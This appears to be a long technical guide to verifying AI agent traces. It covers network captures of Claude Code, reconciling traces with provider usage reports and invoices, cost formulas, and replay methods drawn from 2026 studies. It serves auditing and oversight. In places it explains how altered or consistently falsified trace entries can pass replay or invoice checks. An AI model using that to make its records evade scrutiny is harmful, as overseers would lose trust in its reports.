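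ArkNill began recording on April 1, 2026, after using up a five-hour usage allowance in 70 minutes. By April 22, the relay had logged 45,884 requests in 320 sessions. An earlier count covered 42,363 requests and 4.74 billion input tokens, about 112,000 per request. Cache reads made up 97 percent of those tokens. A missing background call of 540 tokens would be impossible to notice in a total this large, so calls of that size have to be found by matching requests one by one.

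The capture also showed old tool results disappearing from the requests. In the first ten days, ArkNill counted 5,500 events in which Claude Code had cleared old results, removing 18,858 items. In another 167,818 events, results had been cut to fewer than 50 characters once all results together exceeded 200,000 characters. These figures cover 25,558 requests, so there were several events per request, probably because the same shortened result was counted again each time Claude Code resent it. The model must have lost far fewer separate results.

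Both behaviours seemed to depend on settings that Claude Code downloads from a server. To test this, ArkNill made the relay override those settings on April 10. Neither kind of event occurred in the next 4,919 requests on the same machine and account. This sharp change is strong evidence that the settings controlled the clearing and cutting. But because the relay was now changing settings as well as monitoring traffic, later requests from that setup don't represent ordinary Claude Code use.

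The study was less successful at explaining what used up the allowance. ArkNill first suspected hidden thinking tokens, which the capture couldn't show, but withdrew this explanation after another user, seanGSISG, analysed the session files of 178,009 calls and estimated that thinking made up at most 0.1 percent of the usage. That estimate relied on the thinking text in the files, so it would be too low if the files left some out. seanGSISG suggested instead that Anthropic began counting cache reads against the allowance. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and a capture can't test it directly because the calculation happens on Anthropic's servers.

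### The dispute over issue 46917

On April 12, 2026, a user called Adrian-Mteam reported a stranger result in issue 46917 on Claude Code's GitHub page. Adrian-Mteam had captured single calls from several versions of the program, using the same project and prompt. Neoteric, a blog, reproduces these figures, to which the last column adds the ratio of the two:

| Version | Bytes sent | Cache-write tokens | Bytes per token |
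|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.98 | 169,514 | 49,726 | 3.4 |
| 2.1.100 | 168,536 | 69,922 | 2.4 |
| 2.1.101 | 171,903 | About 72,000 | 2.4 |

Version 2.1.100 sent 978 fewer bytes than version 2.1.98 but had 20,196 more cache-write tokens. Neoteric concludes that Anthropic's servers added the tokens and that the model received them. Neoteric also says the count returns to normal if the newer version sends the older version's User-Agent, a header with the program's name and version. This would be important evidence, but Neoteric gives no measurements for it.

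The published figures don't show that the input grew, because cache writes are only one of the three input categories. If the call from version 2.1.98 had read 20,000 tokens from the cache and the call from version 2.1.100 had read none, both would have had a total input of about 70,000 tokens. The same would be true if the older version had sent 20,000 tokens without a cache marker, since they would have counted as uncached input.

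Cache reads could well differ between versions in a test like this. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions in the same directory can share a cache, but a new version usually changes the system prompt or tools and has to build its cache from the start. A version that the tester had been using recently could therefore have had an advantage over one installed for the test. In ArkNill's capture, the first request read something from the cache in 22.2 percent of 158 sessions. The User-Agent test has the same weakness, because if someone runs the newer version twice and changes the header the second time, the second run may read what the first one stored.

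Neoteric mentions a different cache explanation, which is that newer versions reprocess the whole conversation on every turn. This can't explain the results of a test with single calls, because there was no earlier conversation to reprocess.

Anthropic's explanations for other complaints don't fit well either. On the day the issue appeared, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to cmaster11's discussion, *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (2026). He blamed cache misses in long sessions that users had left idle, along with large numbers of skills and background agents. Anthropic later said the bug that cleared old thinking also caused cache misses, which probably led to the reports of allowances running out quickly. But that bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. ArkNill dates its fix to version 2.1.101, which still had the high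 count in Adrian-Mteam's test.

A new tokenizer is a third possibility. The increase was 41 percent, and Willison measured a 46 percent increase for a system prompt from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. A single Claude Code call consists mostly of system text and tool definitions, so a new tokenizer should raise its count by a similar amount. The timing also fits, as the issue appeared between Matrix's observation of April 4 and the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. If Anthropic was trying the new model or tokenizer on newer versions of Claude Code first, that would also explain why the User-Agent mattered. This is conjecture, because the published figures include no recount under the newer tokenizer.

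The bytes per token weakly support a real increase, because under the older tokenizer, 3.4 bytes is closer than 2.4 to the usual figure for English. But tool definitions and code can tokenize differently from English, and a byte count can't replace a recount of the actual request.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Total input in the newer version | Effect of a longer prompt | Recount of the captured bodies |
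|---|---|---|---|
| Cache miss or moved cache marker | About the same | Total stays about the same in both versions | Matches the reported total in both versions |
| Fixed hidden text | About 20,000 tokens higher | Gap stays at 20,000 | About 20,000 below the newer version's reported total |
| New tokenizer | About 40 percent higher | Gap grows with the prompt | Matches the newer total only under the newer tokenizer |
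| Changed request content | About 20,000 tokens higher | Depends on what changed | Newer body is about 20,000 tokens longer |

If Adrian-Mteam kept the usage objects, adding up the three input categories would confirm or reject the cache explanation. The saved bodies would also show any change in the request's content. Otherwise, someone can send one captured body repeatedly under both User-Agent strings, in random order. Putting a new random word at the start of the first tool description each time would prevent cache reads from earlier trials. If the total still depended on the header, the cause would have to be on Anthropic's side. Repeating the test with a much longer prompt would then show whether the increase was a fixed amount or a percentage. As of mid-May, Neoteric had found no explanation from Anthropic.

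## Reconciling traces with usage reports and invoices

An investigator who has neither a network capture nor a request log can still get usage totals, because the provider keeps them for billing. Comparing these with the sums from the trace can reveal missing calls and wrong prices. Unlike matching request IDs, this comparison can't identify the call at fault.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic reports

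tianpan.co recommends a daily job that joins the provider's usage data to the harness's log by request ID, and describes the usage interfaces as returning figures for single requests, or hourly sums for some customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports don't work this way. OpenAI's usage reference defines each row as the sum for one time bucket, and Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* does the same. Neither has a field for a request ID. The join needs a request log, such as the one Amazon Bedrock offers.

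| Report | Time buckets | Request count | Grouping fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage | Minute, hour, day | Yes | Project, user, API key, model, batch, service tier, source |
| OpenAI costs | Day | No | Project, user, API key, line item, source |
| Anthropic usage | Minute, hour, day | No | API key, workspace, model, account, service account, service tier, context window, region, speed |
| Anthropic cost | Day | No | Workspace, description |
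| Anthropic usage, Enterprise plan | Minute, hour, day | Yes | Product, model, context window, region, speed, user group, Slack channel |

Both companies' usage reports list the three input categories separately and break down cache writes by how long the cache keeps them. According to OpenAI's *Costs*, a cost report grouped by line item can also include the quantity billed for each amount. Dividing the amount by the quantity gives the price OpenAI charged, so a $50 line item for 10 million tokens means a price of $5 per million.

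Anthropic now labels its usage and cost reports as legacy and recommends the newer Usage and Cost Analytics API, which can also break down Claude Code's costs by user. Anthropic's *Get Token Usage Over Time* documents the report for Enterprise customers. If that report is grouped, each bucket contains at most the top 100 groups, with no row for the remainder. Adding up the groups may therefore give too low a total, so an investigator should also run the query without grouping.

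If a run has its own API key and OpenAI's usage report gives a request count of 1 for a one-minute bucket, that bucket's token counts belong to a single call, and the investigator can compare them with the trace. This works for an agent that makes a call every few minutes, but not for one with several subagents running in parallel.

Usage reports also lag behind the requests they record. Anthropic's usage and cost data typically appears within five minutes of a request, but Enterprise data can take up to 24 hours. *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* warns that Enterprise figures can change for up to 30 days, and advises customers who need invoice-grade totals to query dates at least 30 days old. An investigator who checks a run on the day it finishes could mistake a late entry for a call that Anthropic never billed.

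Some reports leave out whole products. For Enterprise customers, Anthropic's older usage report excludes Claude Code in the terminal, code editors and the desktop app, while the matching cost report includes Claude Code's usage-based charges. Anthropic says customers can't reconcile the two reports. For other customers, the cost report excludes Priority Tier, a separately priced level of service, although the usage report includes its tokens. Code execution appears only in the cost report.

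### Lining up the two sets of totals

LiteLLM's *Debugging a cost discrepancy* sets out a procedure for comparing the gateway's records with a provider's bill. It works for traces too, with small changes:

1. Choose a period and use the same start and end on both sides, in UTC.
2. Restrict both sides to the same model, API key and workspace.
3. Compare the number of requests.
4. Compare input, output, cache-read and cache-write tokens separately.
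5. Compare the money only after the quantities agree.

Step 1 often goes wrong because Anthropic's buckets start on the minute, hour or day in UTC, while many trace viewers show local time. California is eight hours behind UTC in winter, so an investigator who compares a Californian day with a UTC day has the wrong calls for a third of the period. Over seven days, the mismatch falls to 8 hours in 168, or less than 5 percent. LiteLLM recommends at least seven days of fairly steady use, partly so that a single spike doesn't dominate the comparison. If an agent run lasts only an hour, minute buckets and a separate key work better than a longer period.

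The model name in step 2 should be the one the provider used. Companies often rename models in a gateway, and the gateway may switch to another model when the first one fails. LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* describes separate fields for the route that served a call, the underlying model and the route the client requested. Grouping by the wrong field can split one run across two models, making each part look incomplete.

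Filtering a usage report by workspace or API key can miss some of the agent's calls or include calls from other users. Anthropic gives the default workspace no ID, so a filter that requires an ID will miss it. Calls from the playground, a page for trying out prompts, have no API key in the report. If other people or programs share the agent's key, the totals combine their calls with the agent's. The simplest remedy is to create a new key before the run and leave it idle for a few minutes before and after. Any usage in those minutes would mean something else is using the key.

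Request counts come before token counts because a call missing from the trace lowers both, while an error in reading the usage object lowers only the token count. If the trace and the report both have 400 requests but the trace has a third of the report's output tokens, the likely cause is a miscounted stream. Anthropic's older report has no request count, so its users have to start at step 4.

LiteLLM treats a difference of more than about 10 percent in any category as a sign that the gateway dropped, miscounted or misfiled something. It attributes smaller differences to rounding and to calls around midnight that the gateway and the provider assign to different days. If all the quantities agree within 10 percent but the costs don't, LiteLLM looks for a mistake in its cost formula or an outdated price. The gateway can automate part of this check for OpenAI by comparing its recorded spending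 with OpenAI's cost report for the same UTC days and sending an alert when the recorded share of OpenAI's total falls below a threshold.

The 10 percent threshold is reasonable for a busy gateway but too loose for testing a trace. In a week of 5,000 calls, 500 could be missing without being flagged. If the run has its own key and idle time before and after it, no calls fall near a boundary, so even one extra request in the provider's report needs an explanation.

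Applying the threshold to each category is much safer than applying it to total input. Cache reads made up 97 percent of the input tokens in ArkNill's capture of Claude Code. A trace that recorded only the cache reads would still be within 3 percent on total input but off by 100 percent on uncached input and cache writes.

### From tokens to money

Once the quantities agree, the investigator can calculate what the run should have cost:

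cost = k × [p × (U + aW + bL + rR) + q × O] + S

U is the number of uncached input tokens, W and L are the numbers of tokens written to the short-lived and long-lived caches, R is the number read from cache, and O is the number of output tokens. p and q are the base prices of one input token and one output token. The multipliers a, b and r set the prices of cached tokens relative to p. k combines any discounts and surcharges that apply to all tokens, and S is the charge for services priced separately, such as web searches.

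Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give these multipliers:

| Model | Short-lived write (a) | Long-lived write (b) | Cache read (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models | 1.25 (5 minutes) | 2 (1 hour) | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.25 (30 minutes) | 2.5 (12 hours) | 0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

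Suppose a run on one of the older Claude models used 100,000 input tokens, and let one price unit be the cost of one uncached input token:

| Category | Tokens | Multiplier | Price units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cache writes (5 minutes) | 10,000 | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| Cache reads | 80,000 | 0.1 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 30,500 |

A dashboard that prices all input tokens at the same rate would show 100,000 units, more than three times the bill. The trace is complete and every token is accounted for, so the whole discrepancy comes from the pricing. An investigator who started by comparing costs might have spent days looking for nonexistent calls to explain the 69,500-unit difference.

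Multipliers can also change from one model to the next. The same tokens cost 26,500 units on Claude Opus 5.5 and 24,500 on Fable 5.2. A dashboard that still uses 0.1 for cache reads would overstate the input cost by 15 percent on Opus 5.5 and 24 percent on Fable 5.2.

If caching breaks, the server has to write the 80,000 tokens to the cache again instead of reading them. The input then costs 10,000 + 1.25 × 90,000 = 122,500 units, four times as much as before. The simple dashboard still shows 100,000 units because the number of tokens hasn't changed. That figure was far too high when caching worked and is now 18 percent too low.

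Discounts and surcharges go into k. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, which run when the provider has capacity. On recent models, it charges 1.1 times the standard price for processing that stays in the United States. Fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5. Many logging tools ignore these settings and apply the standard price to every call. If calls worth $1,000 at standard prices include $400 of batch work, these tools record $1,000, but the bill is $800. Grouping OpenAI's usage by batch, or Anthropic's by service tier, shows how much of the difference comes from batch pricing.

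Correct token totals aren't enough to calculate the bill for Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached ones. Two calls with 60,000 uncached tokens each cost a total of 1.2 cents for input, but a single call with 120,000 costs 6 cents. Anthropic's grouping by context window splits requests at 200,000 tokens, so it doesn't separate the two prices. The investigator has to price each traced call individually and add up the results.

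Tools that estimate cost can be wrong when their price data is outdated or incomplete. According to Weights & Biases, its tracing tool Weave uses a fixed table of standard prices, which can lag behind price changes. If a model is missing from the table, Weave may show a cost of $0.00 even though it has the token counts. LiteLLM logs a warning for such calls so that users don't mistake a model with a missing price for a free one.

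Some invoices don't list token counts. When a customer uses Anthropic's own platform through the AWS marketplace, Anthropic applies any negotiated discount and converts the charges into one-cent units, which appear as a single line on the AWS bill. The customer can check that line only against a total in money. The breakdown by category is in Anthropic's console.

### Unmatched usage and unbilled calls

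Even with the right prices, two kinds of leftover can remain. Some billed usage may have no trace, and some traced calls may have no bill. A comparison of totals gives only the net amount:

billed − traced = (billed but not traced) − (traced but not billed)

The common causes are:

| Cause | Leftover | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged background calls, such as titles, compaction or subagents | Billed, not traced | Run one short task on a new key and compare request counts |
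| Provider finished a call after the harness gave up | Billed, not traced | Look for timeouts and retries in the trace |
| Other programs using the same key | Billed, not traced | Look for usage while the agent was idle |
| Trace covers only a sample of calls | Billed, not traced | Read the sampling rate from the settings |
| Request failed before the model ran | Traced, not billed | Look for calls with an error and no usage object |
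| Gateway answered from its own cache | Traced, not billed | Read the gateway's log |
| Duplicate records or artificial messages | Traced, not billed | Count each message ID once |
| Call went to another account or cloud service | Traced, not billed | Check the address and key for the call |
| Provider's report is not yet complete | Traced, not billed | Run the query again later |

When a provider reports more requests than the trace, the size of the extra requests can help identify their source. Suppose the provider reports 12 more requests and 6,480 more input tokens than the trace, an average of 540 tokens per extra request. This is far too small for an agent's main calls, but it matches the size of the title request that OpenCode made in Kimchi's test. Twelve extra requests of 100,000 tokens each would more likely come from a subagent or compaction.

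Retries can leave unmatched entries in either the trace or the bill. A request that timed out can still be billed, but according to tianpan.co it costs nothing if it never reached the server. The harness may log both cases the same way. Gateways such as LiteLLM complicate the comparison further. LiteLLM keeps one count of every attempt it sent to a provider and another of the responses it returned to clients, and the two are not meant to match. The count of attempts is the one to compare with the provider's report.

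Sampling produces the largest gaps and the easiest to explain. Weave lets developers record only a fraction of calls to save storage. At a rate of 10 percent, its token and cost totals cover roughly a tenth of the real usage. Dividing by the sampling rate gives an estimate of the full total, but with a random error. If the tool picks each call independently with probability s out of N calls, the relative standard error of the estimated number of calls is:

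√((1 − s) / (s × N))

If 10 percent of 10,000 calls are sampled, the standard error of the estimated call count is 3 percent, so an estimate 5 or 6 percent too low wouldn't be surprising. For 500 calls, the standard error is 13 percent. The error is larger for tokens because some calls are much longer than others. Sampled traces can therefore confirm that a bill is about the right size, but they can't show that a few percent of calls are missing.

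### Matching totals with wrong runs

Errors in opposite directions cancel. If a harness fails to log six subagent calls in the morning and logs six other calls twice in the afternoon, the day's request count is correct. Comparing hour by hour exposes both errors:

| Hour (UTC) | Traced requests | Billed requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 10:00 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 52 | 46 | −6 |
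| Total | 143 | 143 | 0 |

These figures are invented. If the two differences had been in neighboring hours, the more likely explanation would be that some calls fell into different buckets in the trace and the provider's data.

Hourly totals for a shared API key don't reveal when a harness assigns calls to the wrong run. Suppose runs A and B share a key and run at the same time, each using 100,000 tokens, but the harness records a 20,000-token call from A under B. The trace then shows 80,000 tokens for A and 120,000 for B. Both counts are wrong, but their sum is correct in every hour and category. Giving each run its own key would reveal the error, because the provider would report 100,000 tokens for each.

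Even with one key per run, a trace could have the text or usage of two calls swapped without changing any total. A matching invoice is good evidence that the trace includes about the right amount of usage, but weak evidence about anything more detailed.

### The July 2026 caching fault

In the LiteLLM fault of July 2026, described earlier, the gateway moved system messages from the middle of Claude Code conversations into the system text near the front of the prompt. Each move forced the server to reprocess the conversation after that text. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code adds such a message about every three turns.

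The size of the increase fits the cost formula. If the server wrote all uncached input to the cache at 1.25 times the base price, 100 input tokens would have cost 21.5 price units with 90 percent read from the cache, about 73 with 45 percent, and about 96 with 25 percent. The cost of input would have risen 3.4- to 4.5-fold. The affected teams reported a two- to threefold rise in total spending, which is plausible because the fault didn't change the cost of output.

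The harness's trace would have shown the system messages in their original places, since the gateway moved them afterward. The answers were still correct. Only the split between cache reads and other input changed, which changed the price. The bill showed that something was altering the beginning of the prompt between calls.

LiteLLM's reconciliation procedure would probably have missed this fault. The gateway takes its token counts from the provider's responses, so its records and Amazon's bill would both have shown few cache reads. All five categories and the costs would have agreed within 10 percent. Finding the fault required comparing the bill with earlier ones for similar work. A customer noticed the higher spending on July 6, two days after the release, and sent a detailed report on July 8. LiteLLM released the fix on July 10.

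LiteLLM's tests had missed the fault because they used single requests, which have no earlier call to reuse, and its monitoring didn't measure cache reads. It now runs a weekly test with longer sessions. The test fails if cache reads, cache writes or recorded spending move outside their normal range. An investigator can run a similar check on traces by calculating the cached share of input for each run, R / (U + W + L + R), and comparing it with earlier runs of the same kind.

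This share can also fall without a fault. If a user takes a long break, the cache expires and the next call has to process the whole conversation again. That one call is expensive and the ones after it are normal, whereas the LiteLLM fault returned every few turns. The share also falls on calls routed through Amazon's Converse interface, which doesn't accept system messages inside a conversation. LiteLLM still has to move those messages, so Claude Code sessions on that route keep losing part of their cache.

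## Replaying a recorded run and comparing the results

To replay a run, the investigator runs part of the recorded work again and takes the rest from the trace. This tests the contents of the trace step by step, so it can catch some errors, such as altered text, even when the trace matches the bill.

An agent run depends on the harness, the tools and the model, and a replay can run any one of them again:

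| Replay | What runs again | What comes from the trace | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness replay | The harness | Model answers and tool results | The logged prompts are the ones this harness would build |
| Action replay | The tools, in a restored environment | The agent's actions | The recorded actions produce the recorded outputs and final state |
| Model replay | The model | The logged prompt | The recorded answer is one the model could plausibly give to this prompt |

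A harness replay can't show whether the model really gave the recorded answers. An action replay can't show which prompt led to an action.

### Running the harness on recorded responses

In a harness replay, the investigator starts the same version of the harness with the original task and settings. When the harness calls the model or a tool, a substitute returns the recorded response. The harness then builds its next request as usual, and the investigator compares that request with the logged prompt. The replay makes no real model calls, so it costs little even for a long run.

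The substitute needs a way to find the right response for each call. *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on returning agents to an earlier checkpoint, stores a hash of each call's input next to the model's response or the tool's result. The hash also makes a changed request easy to detect.

Harness replay is good at finding missing calls. If the trace lacks the request that compacted the conversation, for example, the harness makes that request during the replay and there is no recorded response to return. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder whose replay then stops with an error. It also reports an error if a recorded response is left over at the end. A leftover response could be a duplicate or come from another run, or the harness may have changed since the recording.

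Shortened text is harder to find. Suppose a tool returned 5,000 characters and the trace stores only the first 1,000. The replay passes those 1,000 characters to the harness, which builds a shorter request than the original. You can see the fault by comparing the two requests if the logged prompt contains all 5,000 characters. If the logging code also shortened the text in the prompt, the requests match and the comparison misses the fault.

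A harness replay can detect altered text if the change leaves the trace inconsistent. For example, if someone changes a test result from "failed" to "passed" in the tool's record but not in the next logged prompt, the replay finds the mismatch, although a token count probably wouldn't. If they change it everywhere, the trace is consistent and the replay passes.

A faithful trace can also fail a replay check, because the harness may read the clock, list a directory or download settings, and the results can change between runs. ArkNill's capture showed that Claude Code cleared old tool results according to settings from a server, so a later replay could build shorter requests from the same history. Without the original values, the investigator has to expect differences in those parts of the prompt.

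### Chronicle's recordings and cut-point replay

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records a run at its non-deterministic boundaries, the points where running the same code again can give a different result. These boundaries include model calls, tool calls and routing decisions (choices about which step comes next). A developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Every time the program reaches one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers these records by boundary name, so a model call in a loop gives `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and so on.

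In a full replay, Chronicle returns the recorded output at every boundary, and only the code between boundaries runs. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which boundaries run live, and Chronicle returns the recorded output at the others. Its main purpose is to test whether a code change would have prevented a recorded failure.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a refund of the wrong size, a payout to the wrong account and the deletion of a production file. Each agent makes a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one incident, the tool treats a request to sell about $1,000 of stock as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test takes the first model call from the record, then runs the tool and the final model call live. It fails with the original tool, which lets the sale through, and passes with a version that blocks the order because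 it caps the value of a sale.

Cut-point tests gave the right result for the faulty tool, the corrected tool and a harmless rewording in all six incidents. Fully recorded tests, which took every boundary from the record, couldn't tell these versions apart because they never ran the tool. The researchers also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and fully recorded tests detected none. Of the 141 changes that cut-point tests missed, 110 couldn't affect the result on the recorded input, and 31 changed only output fields that the tests deliberately ignored.

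Chronicle's full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times. But all six agents used a fixed function in place of a model, so the result mainly shows that Chronicle returns what it stored. The agents also had no loops or retries, and Chronicle doesn't yet record tool calls that run in parallel.

An investigator can test a single trace entry with cut-point replay by running one tool live on its recorded arguments. A different output points to the tool, its data or its trace entry. The investigator should also compare each new input with the stored one, because Chronicle's own check can miss differences. It stops if the replay calls a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original run did, but swapping two calls with different names doesn't change those counts, and a changed request would still get the recorded answer.

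### Finding the first divergence

Every replay ends with a comparison of two sequences of events. The first difference is the most informative because it may have caused the later ones. If a web search returns a different page at step 5, the requests from step 6 onward will differ even if the trace is accurate.

The comparison works like this:

1. Put both records into the same form. Sort the JSON keys and replace values that are bound to change, such as timestamps and temporary file names, with placeholders.
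2. Start at event i = 1.
3. If neither record has an event i, report a match and stop. If only one does, report a missing or extra event and stop.
4. Compare the type and name of the two events, then their inputs, then their outputs, then the state of the environment afterwards if both records include it.
5. At the first mismatch, report i and the part that differs, and stop. Otherwise, add 1 to i and return to step 3.

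The order in step 4 helps locate the cause. If the inputs differ, whatever produced them behaved differently. In a harness replay, that is the harness. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the cause is in the tool, its data or the recorded output.

The investigator should set the placeholder rules before seeing any results. A rule that hides every number would also hide a changed payment. When subagents run in parallel, each needs its own sequence of events, since the events of different subagents can interleave differently in each run.

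Sometimes it's useful to know how much of the run differs after the first divergence. Comparing calls by position alone doesn't work, because one extra call shifts every later one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool first pairs model calls that share a unique parent ID, then uses identical requests as fixed points, and finally pairs the remaining calls by their position between those points. A changed prompt then appears as one changed call rather than a deletion and an addition.

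### Re-executing recorded actions

An action replay needs the environment in its original state, such as a fresh copy of the software project a coding agent worked on. The investigator runs the recorded commands in order and compares the results with those of the original run. The results are the output of each command, the state the commands leave behind, and the verdict, which is whether the task's tests pass at the end.

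Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replayed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. After every command, they compared the printed output, the return code, the set of changed files and the exact changes to the code. They had prepared 26 rules for masking values such as durations and memory addresses. Of 94 runs, 70 (74 percent) matched at every step. The other 24 printed values that vary between executions, so their mismatches give no reason to doubt the traces.

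In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) re-executed 11,702 actions on the same benchmark and found that 99.99 percent of return codes matched. Part of the difference from Shen and colleagues' result must come from comparing return codes. A return code mostly indicates whether a command succeeded, so a trace with invented output text could pass this check.

When an agent has worked on a user's own computer, the original environment is often unavailable, and the investigator may have to reconstruct it from the trace. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reconstruct the environments of real coding sessions. The agents restored files that appeared in the trace, inferred missing ones and worked out which software had been installed. They then replayed the recorded tool calls, and a judge model scored each result from 0 to 1 for agreement with the recorded one. The mean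 score was 0.9175.

That is a good result for building a benchmark, but weak evidence that the traces were right. The agents used low scores to find defects in the reconstructed environment, repaired them and replayed again. If a trace contained a false file listing, the agents might have created files to match it.

### The AppWorld replay study

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how much the result of an action replay depends on its settings and on what the investigator compares. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Spotify, Gmail and Venmo. They replayed all 71 runs that had failed their task, from an archive of 147 made with GPT-4o. The replays executed the archived code unchanged, without using a model.

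They replayed each run twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 284 attempts. The first condition used the declared settings, including the random seed 123. The second also reset the random-number generator to 123 before every interaction. A run counted as a match under a condition only if both attempts reproduced all printed output, the 12 files of database changes, and the verdict with its numbers of passed and failed tests.

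Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched. With the seed reset each time, 68 did. Weaker comparisons made most of this gap disappear:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring differences in how errors are displayed | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
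| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run never finished within its time limit, so no column reaches 71. Even with ten minutes per attempt, it completed only 84 to 91 of its 99 interactions.

Of the 29 runs that failed to match under the declared settings, 25 printed different text because of login tokens, which are strings an app issues when someone logs in and are unrelated to a model's text tokens. AppWorld chooses each login token's expiry time at random, so a different position in the random sequence gives a different string. Liu and Lu's main test stopped at the first such difference. When they ran the rest of the code, 24 of the 25 runs ended with the right database changes and verdict. The other was the run that never finished.

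This explains why repeated logins affected matching so much. All 41 runs with at most one login matched, both under the declared settings and with the seed reset. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, only 1 matched under the declared settings, and 27 matched with the seed reset.

The other four runs printed the right output and got the right verdict but had different database changes. Different lists of changes can produce the same final data, so Liu and Lu compared the database contents directly. The contents did differ, including in rows for users and text messages in the phone app, and in password-reset codes. The verdict stayed the same because the task's tests don't check every field.

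With the seed reset, all 70 runs that finished reproduced their database changes and verdict. Their output differed only in how two error messages were displayed. The archived traces were therefore probably accurate, and nearly all of the original mismatches came from the replay settings. The original harness may have reset its random numbers in a similar way, but Liu and Lu couldn't confirm this.

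The timing of the database export also mattered. Exporting the changes after the grading program ran would have reduced the number of matching runs from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, because the grader caused the export function to read from a different database. Exporting from the original database objects fixed the problem in all ten affected runs with the seed reset. It's safer to save the state before grading.

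### Matching outputs with different hidden state

One AppWorld run passed every check under both settings. It had 65 interactions and 1,365 requests to the apps, and all the database rows matched at the end too. But the random-number generators were in different states. To see whether this mattered, Liu and Lu added one command to both replays that requested a password-reset code for the same email address. Both replays printed the same response, but the codes stored in the databases differed. When they set both generators to the same seed just before the command, the stored codes matched.

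Login tokens caused a larger effect in the same run. Its 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but all produced the same token with the seed reset. Only the first token appeared in the output, so comparing outputs couldn't reveal this. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to edit a playlist with the first. The app accepted the edit under the declared settings but rejected it with the seed reset, because the logout had cancelled the only token.

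This hidden state may not matter to an investigator who is only checking recorded outputs, but it is important if they use the replay in place of the original run, for example to find out what the agent would have done next.

Starting from a saved snapshot carries the same risk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. The snapshots didn't include the current position in the random sequence. Five copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed always matched one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent failed. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference.

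Rerunning the recorded steps from the beginning with the same seed also worked in all 24 states. This is slower than loading a snapshot but less likely to miss hidden state. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem.

### Sending the logged prompt to the model again

In a model replay, the investigator submits a logged prompt under the original model name and settings and compares the new answer with the recorded one. This works best one call at a time. If the agent is allowed to continue, the first answer that differs changes the next prompt, and later calls no longer correspond to the recorded ones. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp let a hosted model continue, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the original run.

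The answer often changes even when the prompt is identical. In one test, researchers resent three requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same seed. This gave four pairs of answers to compare, and none matched. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted test was very small and used a temperature of 1, which allows random choices. The provider may also have ignored the seed.

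Setting the temperature to zero should remove random choices, because the model then always picks the token with the highest score. Hosted models still vary because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. Rounded to three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01.

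A provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and batch size affects how the hardware groups its additions. The model's token scores therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this small change can alter which one ranks first. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

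Replays vary much more in some setups than in others. Gonuguntla restarted coding agents partway through their runs with the same model at temperature zero. With one model, about half of the restarts repeated the original actions exactly. With another, which stored its numbers in a different compressed format, 90 to 96 percent diverged. The two models ran on the same serving software but also differed in size, so the format may not explain all of the gap.

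*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that reruns an agent from different points to find the step that caused a failure. Its results depend on how faithfully it can replay a run. The output of hosted models varies even at temperature zero, and some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. The tool therefore reports an action-match rate, the share of replayed steps at which the model chose the recorded action, and doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Shah found that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the paper gives no match rate for hosted models.

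A match rate below 100 percent is normal even for a perfect trace. If a model chooses action j with probability p(j), the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree is:

expected match rate = p(1)² + p(2)² + …

If a model chooses one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, a replay should match the recorded action 82 percent of the time on average (0.81 + 0.01). A measured rate of 80 percent would be no reason for suspicion. The same rate would need an explanation if the model almost always repeated itself.

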